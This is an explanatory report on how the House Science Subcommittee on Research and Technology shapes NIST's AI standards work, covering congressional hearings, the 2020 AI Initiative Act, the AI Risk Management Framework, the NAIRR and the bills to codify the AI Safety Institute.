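# The House Science Subcommittee on Research and Technology and federal AI standards

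## What the subcommittee does and how it influences NIST

The Subcommittee on Research and Technology, part of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee), oversees much of the government's civilian science. The two agencies it oversees that matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NIST, part of the Commerce Department, does measurement science and helps develop technical standards. NSF funds basic research at universities. Neither agency regulates AI companies. NIST publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and since 2023 it has also housed the government's center for testing advanced AI models.

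The subcommittee can question NIST's leaders in public, draft bills that give the agency new duties, and propose how much money to provide for them. Nearly all of these actions need the agreement of others, starting with the chair of the full committee, before they have any effect. The subcommittee can't tell NIST what to write in a standard.

### Jurisdiction and leaders

At the start of each two-year Congress, the committee adopts rules that divide its work among its subcommittees, which now number five. The rules for 2025 and 2026, published in the Congressional Record as *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025), give Research and Technology by far the longest list of subjects. The list includes NIST, NSF, computing, cybersecurity standards, technical standards and "conformity assessment" (checking that a product meets a standard), as well as earthquakes, voting machines and nutrition research.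 Artificial intelligence is not on the list, so the subcommittee covers it through computing, standards and the two agencies.

Under the same rules, the chair of the full committee decides whether to send a bill to a subcommittee or keep it for the full committee, approves every formal investigation, and alone can issue subpoenas. Subcommittee chairs need the full committee chair's agreement to set a meeting date. The full committee's chair and ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) also sit and vote on every subcommittee. So although AI standards fall within the subcommittee's jurisdiction, the full committee has often acted on them itself.

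Four people have led the two parties on the full committee since 2019. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, chaired it from 2019 to 2023 and argued that researchers should build ethics into AI from the earliest stage. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, was ranking member under Johnson and then chair until January 2025. He wanted the federal government to lead discussion of AI standards and guidelines, in cooperation with industry. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, succeeded Lucas because their party limits how long a member may lead a committee, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *119th Congress*. Babin has presented AI largely as a contest between nations, and warned in 2019 that repressive governments could put their own values into it if the United States lost its lead. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, has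 been ranking member since 2023 and is likely to become chair after her party's victory in November 2026. She named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026).

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, has chaired the subcommittee since 2025. In 2024 he led a bipartisan House task force that favored regulating AI sector by sector, through existing agencies. His Democratic counterpart, Haley Stevens of Michigan, chaired the subcommittee from 2019 to 2023. She was new to the committee when she became chair, as were the other four Democrats given subcommittee posts (Thomas 2019, *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership*). Stevens describes AI as a race that the country will win through research and a diverse technical workforce. In House Science Committee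 Democrats' *Science Committee Democrats Organize and Announce Subcommittee Ranking Members*, she urged the country to "double down - not retreat".

### Hearings

A hearing is the subcommittee's easiest tool to use. The chair announces it a week ahead, and only two members need to be present to take testimony. Each witness files a written statement and gets five minutes to summarize it. Members of the two parties then take turns asking questions, five minutes each, and may send more in writing for ten days afterwards. The minority can insist on at least one day of testimony from witnesses it chooses. Hearings bind no one, but they create a public record, and members learn which proposals have support.

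On June 26, 2018, the subcommittee held a hearing of this kind with the Energy Subcommittee, titled "Artificial Intelligence – With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility". Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee at the time. According to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she wanted to understand how AI built for one task differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across many tasks. The three witnesses who attended were Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress; Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke for AI4ALL, an education charity. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, had a medical emergency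 and sent written testimony.

Persons told the members that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. Brockman disagreed. When Daniel Lipinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked why, Brockman pointed to the growth in computing power. The amount used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, compared with the 12-fold increase expected from the usual pace of progress in chips. He expected this growth to continue for another five years and concluded that nobody could confidently rule out AGI. Persons answered that human intelligence is very hard to imitate, partly because nobody has properly defined it. Developments since then have fit Brockman's view better than Persons's.

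Brockman wanted the government to start measuring progress in AI, so that forecasts could replace intuition. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether this work needed a new agency, Brockman said that existing agencies could do it, and that he was encouraged by talk of giving NIST "a remit to think about these problems."

Brockman's answer can't have given the committee the idea for NIST's later AI work, because the AI language in Comstock's NIST bill already existed when he testified. Comstock announced at the start of the hearing that she would introduce the bill that same day, and Lamar Smith, then chair of the full committee, planned to take it up the next morning. The language also had a different aim. Smith said it would have NIST continue supporting the development of AI and machine learning, whereas Brockman had asked for a way to track how fast the technology was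 moving. The hearing did show that an industry witness supported a role for NIST.

### Letters, bills and markup

Between hearings, members write letters asking an agency for documents or an explanation. The agency can reply slowly or vaguely, since only a subpoena compels an answer. A ranking member cannot issue a subpoena and must rely on publicity. Lofgren was in that position in 2026 when she demanded answers about NSF money that the Trump administration appeared to be withholding.

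A bill can do more, because a law can oblige NIST to act. Any House member may introduce one. If it is referred to the Science Committee, the next step is a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. The chair must publish the text 48 hours ahead, and a majority of the members must be present to approve the bill. If a subcommittee holds the markup and approves the bill, it goes to the full committee, which normally waits another 48 hours before considering it. Only the full committee can send a bill to the House.

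Comstock's bill, the NIST Reauthorization Act of 2018, went straight to the full committee, which approved it. In the committee's announcement, *SST Committee Approves NIST Reauthorization Act 2018*, she said the bill would help NIST speed up the adoption of AI systems. The committee filed its formal report on September 25, 2018. On the House floor, the Congressional Record shows, Comstock moved to suspend the rules, a shortcut for widely supported bills that requires a two-thirds vote. The House passed the bill, and the Senate received it on September 26 and referred it to its commerce and science committee. It died there, according to LegiScan's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Reauthorization Act of 2018* (2018).

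### Why an authorized sum may never be spent

The 2018 bill also shows that a dollar figure in a Science Committee bill guarantees little. It would have authorized an extra $125 million, or 17 percent, for the account that pays for NIST's laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *NIST Reauthorization Act of 2018*. An authorization is a law that creates a program or sets its duties and a spending level, but does not supply the money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate annual law that other committees write. The House of Representatives' *National Institute of Standards and Technology Reauthorization Act of 2018* (2018) uses typical wording, stating that certain sums "are authorized to be appropriated".

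Even if the Senate had passed the bill and the president had signed it, the law would not have given NIST any extra money for its laboratories. The appropriations committees could have provided all of the $125 million, some of it or none, and the Science Committee could have objected but not overruled them.

Even appropriated money can go unspent. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that the administration seemed to be withholding science funds at several agencies after Congress had mostly rejected its proposed cuts. Lofgren and Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat on the committee, want future laws to be "more prescriptive" about how agencies use their money. That might limit an agency's ability to move funds, but it would not fund an account that appropriators had left without money.

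### How a voluntary standard works

NIST has a legal duty and the money to carry it out, but it works through voluntary standards rather than orders to companies. A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed terms, a way of measuring something, or a procedure to follow. Private standards bodies publish most standards. Engineers and other specialists from companies, universities and government agencies draft the text, comment on it and revise it until they broadly agree. NIST contributes research and people to this process and also publishes its own guides, including the one on AI risk.

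The main international venue for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017, is its subcommittee for AI. SC 42's projects range from basic vocabulary to guidance for other committees that deal with AI applications. Diab, the engineer who chairs SC 42, explains in an overview of its work that members take part by country and each country has one vote.

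The American seat on SC 42 belongs to a private nonprofit, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also provides the committee's secretariat. A volunteer group under INCITS, a US standards body for information technology, works out the American position. INCITS says it set up the group in 2018. INCITS's *AI* lists officers from companies including Google, Microsoft and Accenture. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including Apple, IBM, Nvidia, John Deere, San Jose State University, the National Security Agency and the State Department. NIST also takes part in SC 42, according to Saunders (2022), in a presentation for ANSI. It is one participant among many, and Congress has no seat. If the subcommittee wants more American influence there, about the best it can do is help NIST get the staff and research it needs to be persuasive.

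Companies follow voluntary standards partly because common standards can lower their costs. Israni (2022), whom INCITS lists as chair of the American group, warned that separate national standards could split the market and make compliance more expensive. A company that sells in forty countries would rather meet one standard than forty. Industry therefore has a reason to want common standards, but it may not accept strict ones, and the companies that would have to comply do much of the drafting. A voluntary standard is also easy to ignore unless customers, lawmakers or courts take an interest in it. Large customers write standards into their contracts, lawmakers refer to them in statutes, and a company facing a lawsuit can use its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care.

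### The 2019 hearing and the limits of the committee's reach

A year to the day after the 2018 hearing, the full committee, chaired by Johnson, met to discuss the societal and ethical implications of AI (House Science Committee, transcript of *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told members that the ethical principles technology companies were adopting were a positive start, but that she knew of none backed by public enforcement. She wanted laws requiring companies to assess an AI system's impact before it is used, tell consumers when AI plays a part in decisions about them, give up trade secrecy where it blocks oversight, and protect whistleblowers.

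Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, tested an Amazon facial analysis product and found that it made no errors on white men but misclassified 31 percent of women of color. She proposed a tax of 0.5 percent on the revenue of six large technology companies, which she expected to raise more than $4 billion for research in the public interest. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that the Energy Department's laboratories could be a neutral place to check medical data and algorithms.

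Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the request that best fitted the committee. He wanted the government, perhaps through NIST, to build its own tests for problems such as bias and run them regularly with academic partners, so the public would learn what AI systems do badly and "who they're failing". When McNerney asked about standards from NIST, Clark said that shared test suites could become a loose kind of standard, and that other people's results would give researchers the data to improve that standard. Clark's proposal went further than Brockman's of the year before, which was meant to show how fast AI was advancing, because Clark also wanted to know whether particular systems worked and for whom.

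Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, counted 24 concrete recommendations from the four witnesses and joked that his friends on the Ways and Means Committee would love the AI tax. Ways and Means writes tax law, so Buolamwini's proposal was a matter for that committee rather than the Science Committee. Much of Whittaker's list also belonged to other committees. Consumer protection belongs mainly to Energy and Commerce. Export controls, which govern the sale of advanced AI chips abroad, belong to Foreign Affairs, and the annual spending laws to Appropriations. The subcommittee's list of subjects includes tax, antitrust and regulatory policies that affect technology, so it can hold hearings on them, but it needs the other committees to change those laws. It has more freedom to act on proposals such as Clark's, for research and testing at the agencies it oversees.

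Stevens used the hearing to enter into the record a nonbinding resolution she had helped introduce in support of ethical guidelines for AI. Two Republicans, Lucas in a written statement and Jim Baird of Indiana, who spoke for the party that day, said the committee would spend the next few months on legislation to support a national AI strategy. The committee was still gathering advice that September, when specialists urged it to give priority to ethics, bias and the growing contact between people and robots, according to Nextgov's *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions* (2019). The legislation did not become law until January 1, 2021, as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

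## The 2020 act behind NIST's AI risk framework and the shared research computers

Johnson and Lucas introduced the National AI Initiative Act on March 12, 2020, as a stand-alone bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). The act is more the work of these two full-committee leaders than of the subcommittee. Congress enacted its provisions through the annual defense authorization act rather than as a separate law. The defense act sets military policy, and Congress had passed one every year for about six decades.

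President Donald Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it left in place websites' legal protection for what their users post. The House overrode the veto on December 28, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, called the outcome "a massive step forward for American AI policy". Being part of the defense act probably saved the AI provisions from the fate of Comstock's 2018 bill, because senators rarely ignore the defense bill for months, as they can a science bill.

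### What the act ordered

The act requires the president to run a National AI Initiative, a program of research, education and coordination across agencies, until January 1, 2031. It made the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) responsible for coordination and required it to set up a National AI Initiative Office. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists the office's tasks: support two committees, answer questions from agencies and the public, hold regular outreach, and help agencies share tools and expertise. The act gave the office no power over companies or over other agencies' budgets.

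One of the two committees brings agencies together to write a strategic plan. The other consists of outside experts who advise the president on subjects the act assigns, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence." Brockman and Persons had argued about that subject before the subcommittee in 2018.

OSTP opened the initiative office on January 12, 2021, with the computer scientist Lynne Parker as its first director. Parker left in August 2022, and the office did not become the center of federal AI policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, came from Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*.

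NSF must fund AI research and education and, when Congress supplies the money, a network of AI research institutes. Each institute works either on one sector, such as health or agriculture, or on a problem common to many AI systems, such as trustworthiness. A sector institute must also study the ethics, safety and security of using AI in its sector. Awards last five years, and agencies can extend them. NSF announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, before Congress gave the program a legal basis, and had 25 by May 2023.

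The NSF provisions also reflect Johnson's view that ethics belongs at the start of research. They state that some risks may be apparent "as early as the basic research stage", and they required NSF to report on options for making grant applicants submit an ethics or risk statement.

The U.S. Code gave NIST two years to work with companies, universities and other agencies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". NIST also had one year to write guidance on sharing data and on documenting the data sets that train AI systems, including which populations a data set leaves out. Another provision has NIST support standards for testing AI for bias, but the act did not require NIST to run any tests itself, so it fell short of Clark's request at the 2019 hearing.

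The act authorized $391 million for this work over five years, starting at $64 million in fiscal year 2021 and rising by about 10 percent a year to $93.7 million in 2025. Like the 2018 bill, it authorized the spending but did not appropriate the money.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, better known for subsidizing chip factories, gave NIST further duties to promote safe and trustworthy AI, including more accurate, explainable and secure systems, according to the U.S. Code's *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future* (2022). It also allowed NIST to build testbeds, controlled settings in which researchers look for the conditions that make an AI system fail. The act authorized $15.65 billion for NSF across all fields of science in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated $9.06 billion, 42 percent less. The administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by 28 percent for fiscal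 2026, but McKenzie reported in January 2026 that Congress was on course to keep it roughly level.

### The seven traits and four functions

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023, a little over three weeks after the two-year mark. It had first held three workshops and taken public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework applies to any kind of AI in any industry.

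NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) names seven traits of a trustworthy system. It should be:

- valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it as conditions change
- safe, so that it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountable and transparent, so that people can learn how it works and who answers for it
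- explainable and interpretable, so that users can find out how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy-enhanced, so that it protects personal information
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These traits can conflict. A simple model that a loan officer can explain may predict less accurately than a complicated one, and removing personal details to protect privacy can make it harder to check for bias. The framework leaves such choices to the organization.

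The second half of the document divides the work of managing AI risk into four parts, which NIST calls functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies to the other three. "Map" means working out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the results. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), an online summary, lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories across the four functions.

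### A loan-screening model, step by step

Suppose a bank wants a model to sort applications for personal loans into three piles: approve, refuse, and send to a loan officer.

Under the "govern" function, the bank decides who is responsible before anyone builds the model. It names an executive who can block the launch. It also adopts a written rule that staff must investigate if any group's approval rate falls below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

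Under the map function, the team writes down what the model is for and who could be harmed by its mistakes. It finds that the training data shows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people the bank turned away would have, so the model could inherit the judgment of earlier loan officers. The team also notes that federal law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, so the bank can't use even an accurate model if it can't give those reasons.

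For the measure function, the team runs the model on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The model approves 620 of the men and 465 of the women. The women's approval rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the bank's rule. The team then finds that the model marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children and are poor predictors of who repays. The team also checks accuracy, security and whether the stated reasons match what the model did.

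In the manage function, the executive decides whether to drop the employment-gap variable. Without it, the model approves 600 men and 540 women, a ratio of 90 percent, and the expected share of loans that go bad rises from 3.0 to 3.2 percent. The executive accepts the small increase in bad loans, has loan officers review borderline cases, and orders a monthly check of approval rates. If the ratio falls again, the team goes back to mapping and measuring.

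A second bank could go through the same steps, set its threshold at 70 percent, launch the original model, and truthfully say that it had used the framework too. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes the framework as a process for managing risk rather than a fixed set of controls. Hospitals and car makers can therefore adapt it as well as banks, but a customer learns fairly little about how a product behaves from the claim "we follow the NIST framework".

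### Adoption, and the objection that it binds nobody

The evidence on adoption is mostly anecdotal. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page links to translations and to examples of organizations using the document. These examples show that the framework is usable, but not how many companies use it or whether their products cause less harm as a result.

NIST has built on the framework with a companion for generative AI, which produces text and images, in July 2024 and a concept note for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2026. The consultancy KPMG (2026) described a draft NIST guide to AI and cybersecurity that companies would use alongside the framework, and thought regulators might treat the guide as a benchmark even though it is voluntary.

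The framework also remained in place after a change of president. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST a long list of AI tasks. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to NIST's list of AI mandates. The framework did not depend on that order because it is based on a statute.

Critics object that none of this compels anyone. Some Democrats and progressive advocates argue that voluntary standards won't adequately protect consumers from deepfakes and discriminatory algorithms, according to Legis1, and they want binding rules on safety and on labeling AI content. Whittaker made a similar point about corporate ethics principles in 2019. The objection is true of the 2020 act, which calls the framework voluntary, and NIST has no power to punish the second bank in the example. Supporters can reply that other laws could give the framework legal effect,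 and legislators have tried this in two ways.

The first is the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its stated purpose is to require federal agencies to use the framework, but it would do so indirectly, through standards. NIST would write standards, including minimum requirements, for AI that agencies or their contractors operate, and would keep them consistent with the framework where practicable. Once NIST's director judged a standard ready for wide use, it would go to the commerce secretary, who could issue it under the existing law that lets the secretary make information-security standards binding on agencies. National security systems would be exempt.

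The bill would therefore make part of the framework mandatory, but only for the government and its suppliers. A bank that sells nothing to the government would be unaffected. The bill would also let NIST's director decide when, if ever, a standard is ready.

An earlier version of Lieu's 2026 bill did not become law in the Congress that ended in January 2025, and Lieu filed similar language as an amendment in August 2025, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). The 2026 bill was not among the ten that the full committee approved on June 25, 2026.

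States have taken the second approach. A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 gives a company accused of violating it a defense if the company found the problem itself and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI companion or a comparable framework. Colorado wrote a related defense into its 2024 law on AI in high-stakes decisions, then postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. These defenses give a company's lawyers a reason to favor following NIST's guidance, which for many firms may be nearly as effective as a requirement.

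This reply depends on state laws surviving. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to deter state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. If Congress overrode those laws without putting a similar incentive into federal law, the framework would lose some of its practical force.

### The revision under way

The 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. NIST said in June 2026 that it was revising the document, and the revision was still in progress in August.

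The 2020 act limits how far the revision can go. It requires the framework to define aspects of trustworthiness "including" fairness and bias, so NIST would have a hard time dropping the seventh trait unless Congress changed the law. The act doesn't protect references to misinformation or climate, because its instructions for the framework mention neither. The generative AI companion lists "information integrity" and "environmental impacts" among its 12 risks, and would be the obvious next document to edit. Johnson and Lucas secured a law that requires the framework and outlines its contents, but the administration in office controls much of the rest.

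### The shared research computers

The 2020 act also set up a task force to study whether a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was a sound idea and how to carry it out. The NAIRR would be a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers outside large companies. Training an advanced model takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations.

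The task force's final report, published in January 2023, recommended building the resource at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide money on that scale. Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead directed NSF to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024 with contributions from other agencies and from companies. According to Legis1, the participants include 13 federal agencies and 28 partners outside government. The pilot continued after the order ended, but no statute requires NSF to keep it going.

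Obernolte sponsored the CREATE AI Act, and Stevens is among its cosponsors. The bill would require NSF to establish the shared research resource permanently and give researchers, teachers and students access to data, computing and places to test AI systems, according to a summary in Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). An office at NSF would run it, under a steering group that OSTP chairs (PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*). Obernolte told the committee that as computing needs grow, advanced work "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies" (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

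The full committee approved an earlier version of the CREATE AI Act in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. Obernolte introduced the current bill on March 26, 2025. The full committee marked it up on June 25, 2026 and approved it 29-0, after adding an amendment by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make the pool's resources work with one another. The engineers' association IEEE-USA and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

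The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action after the committee vote as of September 2, 2026. Two weeks later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor. The House then left Washington until after the November election, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also have a draft AI law that would make the research pool permanent and override many state AI laws. The override makes the draft much more contentious than the CREATE AI Act, which passed committee with no votes against it.

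Unless both chambers pass the CREATE AI Act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the election results that give Democrats control of both chambers in the next Congress. Obernolte will lose the subcommittee chair as a result, but the change of majority may not hurt the bill, since 26 of its 35 sponsors are Democrats. Funding is the harder problem, because even a permanent NAIRR would need appropriators to pay for the computers every year.

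## The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

NIST's center for testing advanced AI models, like the pilot for shared research computers, began without a law specifically creating it. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. The department could create it without new legislation because NIST already had legal duties on AI testing and standards, and a department can generally organize its own offices to carry out such duties. But a later commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close an office set up this way.

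Two days before the announcement, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It gave NIST 270 days to write several guides, including the generative AI companion to its risk framework and another on building AI software securely. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

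The order gave these tasks to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. It did not create the institute, although members of Congress and reporters often said it had. The institute was therefore able to stay open when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. It also drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse, ran a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations, and brought similar institutes abroad into an international network.

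### The December 2023 letter

Six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on December 14, 2023, when the institute was six weeks old. Lucas and Lofgren signed for the full committee, and Obernolte and Foushee for the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee. Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican who then chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee, signed with Stevens, its ranking member.

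The members supported NIST's work on trustworthy AI but criticized the research field it was entering. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes them as writing that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been revised enough in response to expert criticism. Researchers also disagreed about what the field covered and how to define its terms. The members warned that developing good tests for successive generations of language models could take years and that "this work should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right."

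The members also worried about who would receive the institute's planned funding for outside research. They wanted NIST to choose recipients openly and hold them to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and they asked for a briefing on how it would do so.

One likely recipient was RAND, a nonprofit research organization, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. RAND had ties to wealthy technology donors and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risks. The members objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the planned grants. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process. An anonymous AI policy specialist questioned whether RAND should take government money for this work while accepting money from Open Philanthropy,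 a foundation close to effective altruism.

NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would reply "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom. On December 19 NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models. The request made its work more open, but may have been unrelated to the letter, since the executive order already required NIST to write guidance on the subject.

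With the letter, the committee's leaders from both parties showed NIST that they would be watching how it spent the money, though the letter could not stop a grant. NIST would need their support if it wanted a law to protect the institute.

### Money and buildings

Several of the members who had criticized the institute's plans later asked Congress to fund it. On February 22, 2024, Stevens and Obernolte led a letter asking House appropriators for an additional $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lofgren, Lieu, Baird and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, also signed. Four senators, two from each party, had made a matching request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). The December letter therefore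 reads more as a complaint about NIST's methods than as opposition to the institute.

The institute got its first $10 million, but in the same year Congress cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 percent. In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million, as a one-time payment, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer system upgrades across the government. Stevens welcomed the money but told FedScoop that AI safety work needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations."

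NIST also struggled to maintain its buildings. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that mold had forced some employees out of their offices, that others covered equipment with plastic sheeting because the roof leaked, and that researchers slept in their laboratories to protect experiments during power cuts. A National Academies review had found in 2023 that more than 60 percent of NIST's facilities fell short of federal standards for building conditions. The institute could do much of its work on rented computers, so the leaks affected it less than they would a physics laboratory. But it was competing for the same agency's money, and for specialists whom AI companies could pay far more.

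### Two bills to codify the institute

The executive branch had set up the institute by itself, and in 2024 both chambers considered bills to put it into statute. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) in April with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Obernolte introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) in September, with Lieu, Lucas and Lofgren as cosponsors.

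The table compares the House bill as introduced with the Senate bill as its committee amended it.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Main duties | Research ways to measure AI reliability, security and safety; test what systems can do; assess risks to national and economic security | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI; support red-teaming; publish tools for defending AI systems and detecting AI-made content |
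| Other programs | None beyond a consortium | Testbeds with the Energy Department, public data sets, grand challenges, alliances on standards |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | No amount stated |
| Limits | No new enforcement power; no agency may use what a company shares to regulate that company | No new enforcement power; only the company and the institute may see material the company calls confidential |
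| End date | After six years | None for the institute; testbeds end after seven years |

The House bill was deliberately narrower. A spokesperson for the committee's Republicans told FedScoop that they had left out the testbeds, prizes and international work because NIST could do these as part of its core activities. The bill also made the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have had no duty to open it if Congress provided no money.

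In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, preferred the House bill's mission, which put more emphasis on safety, and the Senate bill's name for the office, which matched those of similar bodies abroad. It considered $10 million too little. The table also compared staffing, listing 15 appointments until 2029 for the House center and 30 until 2035 for the Senate institute. These were appointments under a special power to hire technical experts outside the normal process, and either office could have employed other people as well.

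The group objected mainly to the House bill's ban on using shared information to regulate a company, calling the ban "highly risky". Suppose a company lets NIST test an unreleased model, and the tests show that the model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. Under the House bill, no federal, state or local agency could have used what the company had provided to regulate that company. The argument for the ban is that sharing was voluntary, and a company that expects its cooperation to be used against it can refuse. The Senate bill would have caused some of the same difficulty, because the institute could not have shown another agency the company's confidential material. The Future of Life Institute wanted a national security exception to that restriction, which would have been a sensible change to both bills.

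### The September 2024 markup

The full committee marked up the House bill on September 11, 2024, two days after Obernolte introduced it. The bill was one of nine on the agenda, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (Lofgren, 2024). The committee approved all nine by voice vote, so there is no count of votes for or against.

The debate was mostly about funding. According to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*, Lofgren called the bill strong but said it "significantly underfunds the activities" it assigned to NIST. Stevens offered an amendment to strike the $10 million figure, which would have let appropriators provide more. She pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending millions more on their own institutes.

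Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" for now and that removing the figure would amount to a blank check. He said it was double the $5 million NIST had spent on all its AI work in fiscal 2024. That comparison is hard to reconcile with FedScoop's report that the institute's funding that year was $20 million. The bill offered no increase over the institute's first appropriation. Stevens withdrew the amendment, saying "the point had to be made", and Lucas said he was happy to keep discussing the amount.

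Lofgren was also disappointed that the bill dropped "safety" from the name. She accepted that the mission would stay the same but expected the change to cause confusion at home and abroad. The committee's Democratic staff thought the two chambers could settle their differences in conference, the negotiation that produces a single text.

### Supporters and opponents

The institute's supporters were an unusually broad group. On October 21, 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to codify the institute before the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). Its 66 signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin, as well as Carnegie Mellon University, the consumer group Public Knowledge and several organizations that campaign for AI safety.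 They argued that other countries would write the rules if the United States did not keep its own institute going. An earlier letter, in July, had made the more commercial argument that voluntary standards would reassure ordinary businesses hesitant to use AI.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was the most prominent opponent. The committee approved the Senate bill by voice vote in July 2024. According to MeriTalk, Cruz said at the markup that the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from large technology companies. He objected to the attention NIST's generative AI guide gave to misinformation, environmental effects and bias.

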